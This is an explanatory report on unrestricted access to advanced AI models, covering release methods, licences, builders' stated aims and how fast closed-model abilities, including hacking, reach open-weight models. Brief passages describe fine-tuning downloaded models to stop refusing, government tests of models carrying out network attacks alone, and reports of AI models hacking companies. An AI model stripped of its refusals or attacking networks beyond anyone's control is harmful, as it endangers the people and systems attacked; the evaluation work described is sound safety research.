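# Unrestricted access to advanced AI: effects on society and on the aims of its builders

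## What does unrestricted access to an AI model mean?

Unrestricted access to an AI model means that anyone can use it for any purpose, and that nobody can take it away, including the company that made it. Some companies come close to this by publishing their models for download. Others keep their models on computers they control and set conditions for using them. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over this choice since at least 2019. The same model can help a student write software or a fraudster write to a thousand victims, and companies that all say they want AI to go well disagree about which policy will achieve that.

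### Models, weights and safeguards

An advanced AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, and often images, and computes a likely continuation, such as an answer, a piece of code or the next command for a computer to run. Its output depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and change it. In this report, "builders" are the companies, laboratories and state-backed groups that train advanced models and decide who may use them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on computers that its builder or a partner controls.

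Others can continue training a model after its builder has finished. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes how the model behaves and needs far less data and computing power than making a model from scratch. A law firm can use it to teach a model its house style, and someone else can use it to make the same model stop refusing requests.

Builders use two kinds of safeguards against harmful use. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they run filters, monitoring and account bans on their own servers. The trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so a downloaded copy keeps them, but it loses the safeguards that run on the servers. Its new owner can then weaken the refusals with fine-tuning.

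### From internal use to full publication

The usual classification of release methods comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a website where builders post models for download. Solaiman looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and sorted their release methods into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the builder can still do |
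|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or chosen samples | DeepMind's Gopher | Anything, including deleting the model |
| Gradual or staged | Smaller versions or selected partners first, more later | GPT-2 in 2019 | Delay or cancel the next stage |
| Hosted | A chat window or an app | Midjourney | Watch use, filter requests, ban users, replace the model |
| Paid interface (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 | The same, and cap each customer's use |
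| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT | Take down its own copy, go to court over the licence |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J | The same as for a download |

For a builder that cares about control, the big step on this scale is from the paid interface to the download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the builder of a hosted service can block a user at any moment and shut down misuse as it appears. But people who download the weights can keep them and run them unmonitored. Taking the files off a hosting site makes them harder for newcomers to find but doesn't affect existing copies. According to the OECD's *AI openness*, the builder has effectively lost control over use after release.

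Publishing the training data and code as well helps science because outsiders can then check what a model learned from and try to repeat the work. It adds much less for someone who only wants to run the model. Few releases include the data and code. The common label "open source" obscures this because in AI it mostly means open weights, as People's Daily explains in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

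### Releases from GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI set the early precedent for cautious release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. The method was contentious even then, and it depends on the builder keeping control of what it has not yet released. In 2022, Stability AI took a similar approach with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, offering a hosted version before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

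The best-known leak followed Meta's offer, in February 2023, to share the weights of its first Llama language model with researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files for anyone to copy. In a paper also published that February, Solaiman described a trend towards closure, with small language models mostly open and the most powerful ones, especially those from large companies, mostly closed.

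That pattern did not hold. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a high-performing, low-cost reasoning model. It also published smaller models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), the smallest of which could run on a personal computer. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two open-weight models under a permissive licence. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b* (2025). By the OECD's count, more than half of the commercially available models of 2025 had open weights.

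In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. At launch, Moonshot said in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed two closed American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat the others in the comparison. TechInformed reported that American and British government evaluators have tested its hacking ability. A further-trained version, K3.1 Pro, followed on October 23. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing that version's weights, according to Constantin in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The weights were public by November 5, when TechNode covered them in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

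For both models, Moonshot opened its hosted service first and published the weights shortly afterwards. The gap was about two weeks for K3.1 Pro, during which Moonshot could still have decided to withhold them.

### Who, what for, and for how long

People debating openness often confuse three limits that can exist separately: who may use a model, what they may use it for, and whether anyone can withdraw access later.

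The builder of a closed model can limit who uses it by age, country, payment or proof of identity. Solaiman and colleagues note that some ways of verifying users are more reliable than others, and that blocking a region also shuts out people there who would have benefited. If the model can be downloaded, the check applies only to the first copy, because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague, who can pass them to anybody. Solaiman therefore calls restrictions on downloads unreliable, though still something of a barrier.

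Limits on what people may use a model for also work differently in the two cases. On a hosted service, the builder can read requests, refuse some of them and act on patterns of abuse. With a downloaded model, it can rely only on the refusals it trained into the weights and on the licence. Some licences forbid particular uses, and even BLOOM, which Solaiman classes as fully open, comes with conditions on how people may use it. Such terms are hard to enforce because the licensor cannot see what people do with their copies, and lawsuits take time and money.

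Hosted and downloadable models differ most in whether access can be withdrawn. A hosted service can cut off one person or everyone in an afternoon, but nobody can recall files already on other people's machines. People's Daily, citing China's industry ministry, reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models alone. Even if most of those are repeats or automated, no recall could reach every copy.

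The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how restricted a model is. If almost anyone can sign up for a closed chatbot and a billion people use it, access is still restricted, because the builder can refuse a request for help with a weapon, close the account behind it and retire the model. By contrast, Meta meant the first Llama for a short list of approved people, but once the first of them had the files, Meta had no way to get them back.

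### What it takes to use Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how these limits play out in a large recent release. Under the licence that Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, anyone may run, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, subject to a few conditions:

- A business that sells other people access to language models, and that takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months together with its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
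- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.
- Purely internal use is exempt from both of these rules.
- All use must comply with the law. There is no other restriction on purpose, and no clause under which Moonshot could end the permission at will.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared these terms with those of Kimi K2 a year earlier, which only required displaying the name. The new terms are stricter, but the added restrictions apply to large cloud companies, which Moonshot can identify and sue. The licence protects a share of revenue, but it is not a safeguard against criminal use. A ransomware gang is already breaking the law, Moonshot is unlikely to learn that it exists, and it would ignore Moonshot's demands if it were found.

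Hardware is a more serious obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are essentially its weights. Most take up four bits each. If all of them did, the model would be 1.4 terabytes, but some parts use 16 bits, which brings the download to 1.56 terabytes, according to a guide to the model from Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips. Downloading it takes about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

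Running the model is harder than storing it, because the model has to be held in fast memory to run at a useful speed. K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces the calculation to about 104 billion parameters per token, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

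So almost nobody can run the full model at home, but a determined hobbyist can run a compressed copy. Unsloth's guide *Kimi K3* offers one of 594 gigabytes, which needs about 610 gigabytes of memory. A top-end workstation can run it, as can a large Mac Studio linked to a second machine, but an ordinary laptop has far too little memory. Compression reduces quality, and the small copy picks the same next token as the full model about 79% of the time. A computer with less memory can still run the copy by reading from disk, but much more slowly. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes. Two equally "open" models can therefore differ greatly in who can use them, which is the main point that Solaiman and colleagues make about release and access.

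Renting enough hardware to run K3 is within the means of a small business, a university group or a criminal with a moderate income. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the project that develops vLLM, free software for running models, puts the practical minimum at eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of AMD's MI355X, or sixteen of Nvidia's previous generation, the B200. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for the eight B300s, or roughly $2,900 for a 40-hour week, and estimates that it takes about an hour to go from an empty account to a working model. Hyperstack, a competitor, got K3 running on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour. Both companies are advertising their own services, but customers can rent at these prices. The customer gets a private copy for a small team, which it can also fine-tune. Runpod's single machine holds about an eighth of the text that K3 can in principle take in at once, and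 Moonshot AI recommends 64 chips or more for serving many users.

Most people will do none of this and will use K3 on somebody else's computers. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Using a host brings back some of the limits, because the host can monitor its customers and set its own rules. Databricks, for instance, forbids customers from using the Kimi models on its service to build competing models, while Moonshot's licence for the downloaded K3 has no such ban. But a customer whom Moonshot bans can move to another host the same day, and one whom every host turns away can still run K3 on rented chips, as long as some company will rent to them.

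## What did the builders say they wanted?

AI builders have described their aims in founding statements, charters and open letters, and a lawsuit has revealed some of their private emails. Their public and private statements do not always match, and several builders have changed their minds. OpenAI's founders argued early and prominently for giving powerful AI to everyone, but began to retreat from that position within a month.

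### OpenAI's plan to give AI to everyone

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing the technology, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the results so that they belonged to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation drawn largely from Musk's later lawsuit.

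OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", to encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and to share any patents. The version on its website today says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the launch-day copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) has "as is possible safely". If OpenAI removed "safely", it probably did so within days, because the blogger Scott Alexander quoted the shorter wording in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) six days after the launch.

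Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that many AIs, held by many people, would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nobody could stop a single AI far more powerful than the rest. Musk told Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Greenspun reproduces Musk's remark in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (2023).

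The argument works only if the many AIs have roughly equal power and their owners can control them. Alexander thought both conditions would probably fail.

### Alexander's objection

Alexander asked readers to imagine people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists find a design that anyone can build from car parts, and they post the instructions to every household. That ends the risk of monopoly, but somebody soon builds a bomb incorrectly and destroys half the world.

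For AI, he described a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests a system until she is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral skips the testing and works faster. Dr. Good can win only if she has an advantage, such as having the best researchers. If she publishes her methods as she goes, Dr. Amoral can build and switch on the finished system while she is still testing. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer in the world determine how soon the system is switched on.

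The objection assumes that AI will go from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to react (a "hard takeoff"), and that such a system will be very hard to control. Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan would make sense if progress were slow and control easy, because it would keep any single owner from gaining too much power. But he thought monopoly was a much smaller danger. Competitors had overtaken Microsoft, governments can break up companies, and even a world run by Google seemed to him far better than human extinction.

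Critics of secrecy reply that this underrates the danger of concentrated power. The essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* is by a writer who once thought the best protection was for well-meaning people to build AGI first. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) The writer now expects even well-meaning people to be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), also argues that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, so more researchers should be able to work on the most capable systems.

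These are good arguments against secrecy, but they do not show that everyone should have the weights. The first writer proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, outside scientists can study them, and terrorists cannot download them.

Alexander now calls himself neutral on open-weight models, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026 on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. In 2015 he had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy run a leading laboratory. Advanced AI turned out to need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to train and run models, so most people can use an open-weight model but can't build a better one. Hobbyists are therefore no longer contenders in the race he described, but a government or large company with its own data centres could still take the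 role of Dr. Amoral.

### From sharing the science to sharing the benefits

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sent Alexander's essay to Musk and warned that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to Musk and summarised the danger as an unscrupulous person with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" using OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails published the exchange from the court record in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

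He did not dispute the reasoning. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".

Musk later took a different position, complaining on Twitter in February 2023 that OpenAI, which he had named for open source and meant as a counterweight to Google, had become a closed, profit-maximising company (Fortune, 2023). After he sued, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's words to show that Musk had agreed with them, though the quotation in its post ends just before the remark about recruitment. The emails support OpenAI's claim that Musk knew of the planned change, but they also show that the founders were promising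 the public more openness than they privately expected to maintain.

The need for money pushed OpenAI in the same direction. Its leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI had described itself as free of any "need to generate financial return", but it now needed investors, and therefore revenue.

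In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use its influence so that AGI benefits everyone, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It no longer promised to distribute AI itself as widely as possible, and it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

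Altman's *Our principles* (2026) combines the old language with the newer caution. It sets the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Altman says OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2 was misplaced but led to its present method of releasing systems step by step and learning from each. He also says OpenAI may at times have to limit what users can do in return for more resilience against new dangers.

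### Meta's retreat and return

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, kept arguing for open models long after OpenAI had stopped publishing its best ones. In a 2024 letter he called open source necessary for a good future with AI, because it would give more people access and prevent power from concentrating in a few companies. He also had commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) noted that he had reserved the option to stop releasing open models.

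On July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that AI beyond human ability was in sight, that it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The following April, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. At first, outside developers could use it only through a private preview for selected partners, which made it more restricted than rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

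Meta did so within months. In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer, and on October 15 the company published a much larger one, described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The larger model has 816 billion parameters and fits on two linked Mac Studio computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because of the risks of open weights and included "limited commercial terms" in its licence.

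Zuckerberg explained his reasons in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejects the hope of perfecting one benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and any single system would have to favour some over others. He argues that safety should come from a balance of power instead. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they didn't deserve to win, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk others were raising.

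The comparison with lawyers assumes that both sides gain equally, but the balance Zuckerberg describes elsewhere in the essay depends on the state staying ahead. He expects police and armed forces to have more compute than criminals and sometimes better models, and he wants governments to see new models before training is finished.

Chan and Ortutay reported criticism of the essay from two sides in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open AI matters, but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models.

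### Anthropic's two nightmares

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, keeps its best models closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his fears in the January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Jeremy Kahn, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings.

Six months later, in a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei restated two "nightmare scenarios" from the essay and denied wanting to ban open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger AI than the United States and uses it to gain lasting military superiority or carry out extreme repression. His second is that people misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models do not behave as intended.

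Open weights matter mainly for the second fear. On the first, Amodei considers it irrelevant whether the dangerous model is public, since the worst one might be trained in secret and given only to the army. He also doesn't accept that publishing weights would spread power, as Zuckerberg hopes. In August, according to Jason Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026), he argued that AI improves with the resources spent on it, so open models merely shift power to whoever has the most chips.

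### Chinese builders and the Chinese state

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open release was more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only a temporary advantage. Graham Webster, an outside observer, sees practical motives too in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026): open release brings Chinese start-ups attention when they are looking for investors and staff, and a shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model.

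The Chinese state wants both openness and control. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster points out that the second of Xi's four main points was to keep AI secure and controllable, and that he ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. Some observers took Xi's call for openness as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control.

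### Five aims and how each could fail

These statements reduce to five aims. For each, the table gives an observation that would show that unrestricted access had defeated it.

| Aim | Who has declared it | What would show defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Xi | Mass deaths or the collapse of essential services, in which a freely available model gave help that the attackers could not have got elsewhere, or acted beyond anyone's control |
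| Sharing benefits widely | OpenAI, Meta, Xi | Release leaves most people no better off than closed services would have, because the gains go to owners of compute or because a disaster leads governments to cut off access |
| Earning revenue | OpenAI since 2017, Moonshot through its licence | A builder cannot pay for its next model because customers get the released one elsewhere |
| Keeping a national lead | Anthropic and Meta for the United States | A rival country catches up sooner than it could have without the released weights |
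| Having the system behave as intended | OpenAI, Anthropic | Copies in wide use do what the builder trained them not to do, and the builder cannot correct them |

Every test needs a comparison with what would have happened if the builder had kept the model closed. If a gang uses Kimi K3 to break into a hospital's network, that counts against release only if the gang could not have done it with older tools or another model. Researchers call the harm that a release adds its marginal risk. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

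Downloads are weak evidence that the benefits are shared. People may have a model but lack the machines to run it, and Amodei's point about chips suggests that those with the most compute will gain the most from the same model. Access may also not last. Alexander expects governments to ban open-weight models after the first serious attacks.

Amodei takes a national lead to mean having the strongest models. Webster describes another kind of success, in which Chinese models have entered workflows around the world and their users may go on to buy Chinese cloud services. A country that publishes weights may lose the lead Amodei describes but gain the adoption Webster describes.

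The last aim raises the question of whose intentions count. A new owner who retrains a model to stop refusing requests has made it behave as they intend. Zuckerberg, who wants people to direct AI for themselves, might count some such changes as a success. But Meta's extra safety training shows that there is some behaviour it does not want owners to change.

### Where the aims conflict

No release policy serves all five aims fully. Publishing a model's files lets a clinic run it without paying, but also makes it available to rival governments and criminals. A subscription brings in money for safety research and the next model, but excludes people who cannot pay unless there is also a free version. OpenAI's promise to stop competing would put safety ahead of revenue, and perhaps ahead of the national lead, since the charter does not require the other project to be American.

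Builders can also share an aim and disagree about how to reach it. Amodei and Zuckerberg both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation because distillation brings Chinese models to within months of American ones. Zuckerberg defends distillation as learning from what anyone can observe, and says America cannot lead if it restricts itself. He has warned that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

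For Meta, wide distribution is an aim in itself as well as a means. If the danger is that a few institutions control superintelligence, publishing the weights of a powerful model makes some progress against it immediately. If someone later used a copy in an attack, that would count against the aim of preventing catastrophe, but people would still have the model. Sutskever's version of openness requires that the benefits be widely shared, so a closed model that gives everyone free medical advice would satisfy it, while published weights that enriched only a few cloud companies would not.

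Even Meta limits which models it releases openly. Before publishing Muse Spark Open, it tested the model against thresholds for the most severe risks. Under Meta's own rules, the model would have stayed closed if it had failed.

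## How long does a new capability stay in few hands?

Keeping a model closed delays other people's unrestricted access to its abilities, but usually not for long. Other builders are training similar models, and some publish the weights. In 2026 the best open-weight models usually matched closed models that were three to seven months older, although the gap was wider on some tests.

The preparation window is the time between when an ability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. During this window, the builder can still block attackers. The window closes partly because training gets cheaper every year and partly because later developers can avoid much of that cost.

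### Why an ability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a simple model of how falling costs spread AI capabilities. In one of its examples, the cost of training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

In the model, a builder invests a sum of money, i, in compute. The amount of compute it gets, b, depends on how many operations a dollar buys. This is hardware price performance, f_h:

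b = f_h(i)

The builder then uses the compute to train a model with performance p, such as its accuracy on a test. Better algorithms get more performance out of the same compute. This is algorithmic efficiency, f_a, and the model assumes that the builder has enough training data:

p = f_a(b)

Together, the two equations give performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. A given investment therefore buys more performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

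The same improvement also makes any fixed level of performance cheaper. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes performance p*, and training a model to that level costs i* today. Next year, spending i* will produce a model that performs better than p*. Since performance rises with spending, a builder will be able to reach p* for less than i*. This is the access effect, and it lets more builders afford the ability each year.

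### Why the leaders get there first

Pilz and colleagues imagine a frontier company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, nobody can train a model with some new ability. As chips and algorithms improve, the frontier company gets there first because it has the largest budget. The mid-sized company follows after more improvement, and eventually the individual does too. By then the frontier company has much better models, because the same improvements let it get more performance from its own budget.

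This applies to dangerous abilities as much as to useful ones. If an AI model can one day design a new pathogen, the first such model will probably belong to a company with a very large budget, and others will be able to train one later.

Growing budgets and secrecy help the leading AI developers stay ahead for longer. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail but published almost nothing about GPT-4's. The leaders' best methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when something leaks or when rivals work them out independently.

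One exception is that a dangerous specialised model could come from a small laboratory first, since such models can need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did. Followers can also catch up completely when there is little left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps much.

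A builder may be the first to have a capability without knowing it. Overall performance rises smoothly with compute, but a particular ability may appear abruptly, and a builder that tests too little may discover it only after release.

### A $300 million example

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $300 million to train would cost $50 million a year later and about $8 million after two years. If the price performance of chips also keeps doubling every two years, the cost would fall about 8.5-fold a year.

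| Years later | Cost with better algorithms | Cost with better algorithms and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| 1 | $50 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $8.3 million | $4.2 million |
| 3 | $1.4 million | $0.5 million |

A rival with $30 million, a tenth of the leader's budget, could afford the training run after about 15 months if only algorithms improved, or about 13 months if chips improved too.

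These figures cover only the final training run. The rival must also pay for staff, data, failed experiments and the computers that serve its users. The example assumes that progress is steady, that it helps small training runs as much as large ones, and that the rival learns each new method as soon as the leader does. Secrecy makes the last assumption doubtful, and would make the rival slower than the table suggests. But the rival may not have to train the model from scratch.

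### Published weights, theft and distillation

When one builder publishes its weights, everyone else can have that level of performance without paying for training, and they can rent the hardware they need to run it. The individual in the three-builder example then no longer has to wait until training is cheap enough for one person. The wait ends when the first builder that can afford the training decides to publish, so the mid-sized company's customers, competitors and enemies can all get the model on the same day.

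Theft can spread a capability even faster, because a thief may take a model before its builder releases it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A stolen model may not reach the public, since a government that steals one has good reason to keep it secret. But if the thief posts the files online, as somebody did with the first Llama, access is no longer limited to a few.

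Distillation copies a model's behaviour without needing its files. It uses a strong model, the "teacher", to train another one, the "student", usually in four steps:

1. The developer collects many prompts, such as programming problems.
2. The teacher answers them, and the developer saves the answers.
3. The developer throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. The developer fine-tunes the student on what remains.

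A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens the teacher wrote. The penalty for each of these tokens is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave it. The penalty is 2.3 when q is 10% and 0.1 when q is 90%. Training lowers the total penalty over all the saved answers, so the student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written.

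A developer who has the teacher's weights can also see the probabilities of the tokens the teacher did not choose. The student can then learn which alternatives were almost as likely as the chosen token and which were very unlikely. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text. Some builders also hide the reasoning their models write before answering, which is often the most useful part to copy.

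Distillation saves money because the teacher model's developer has already paid for the trial and error that produces good answers. The student model's developer still needs a capable model to start from and compute for fine-tuning. The student learns mostly about the kinds of problem in the prompts, and it picks up the teacher's mistakes. Developers also cannot distil a model until they have some access to it.

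Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest that followers use less training compute than better algorithms alone would allow. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. They scored 150 and 148 on Epoch's general index, but by Epoch's estimates K2.5 took only about an eleventh of the training compute. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only 2.3 in that time. Distillation, Moonshot's own inventions or training aimed at the tests might explain part of the difference. But Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", so the real ratio could be quite different.

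### The lag in general ability

Epoch has measured the lag between closed and open-weight models most systematically. Its index combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

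The estimated lag depends heavily on how Epoch defined "not significantly better". Test scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months. Open models have not necessarily fallen further behind, since the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one covers only five months.

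Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and a simpler method. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model on this index on December 1, 2026, was 175 days behind.

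A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model coming out. Averages like Epoch's include these waiting periods.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. This means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI and so has an interest in showing that open models are close behind, but its figure is near Epoch's.

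These dates all mark when people could download a model, but the largest models are too big to run on a home computer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a separate analysis in August 2025 found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A new ability therefore takes months to reach anyone who can rent a server, and may take several more to reach people with a gaming PC.

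### The lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

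One part of the July study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Some suited a technically minded beginner, and others needed an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

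The other part tested whether models could carry out a whole attack alone on a simulated network, or "cyber range". The range AISI described in most detail has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when new.

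AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The ranges also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not spend extra effort getting the best performance from them.

The open models were also cheaper. At the builders' advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, so a fairer comparison is the cost of short tasks that both models being compared always solved. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The price of one attempt with either Opus model would pay for dozens with V4-Pro.

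In the spring of 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI would not predict whether open models could repeat them. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so this level of ability stayed in few hands for about five months. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), a successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

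AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July. But the model released at the end of it is now much more capable.

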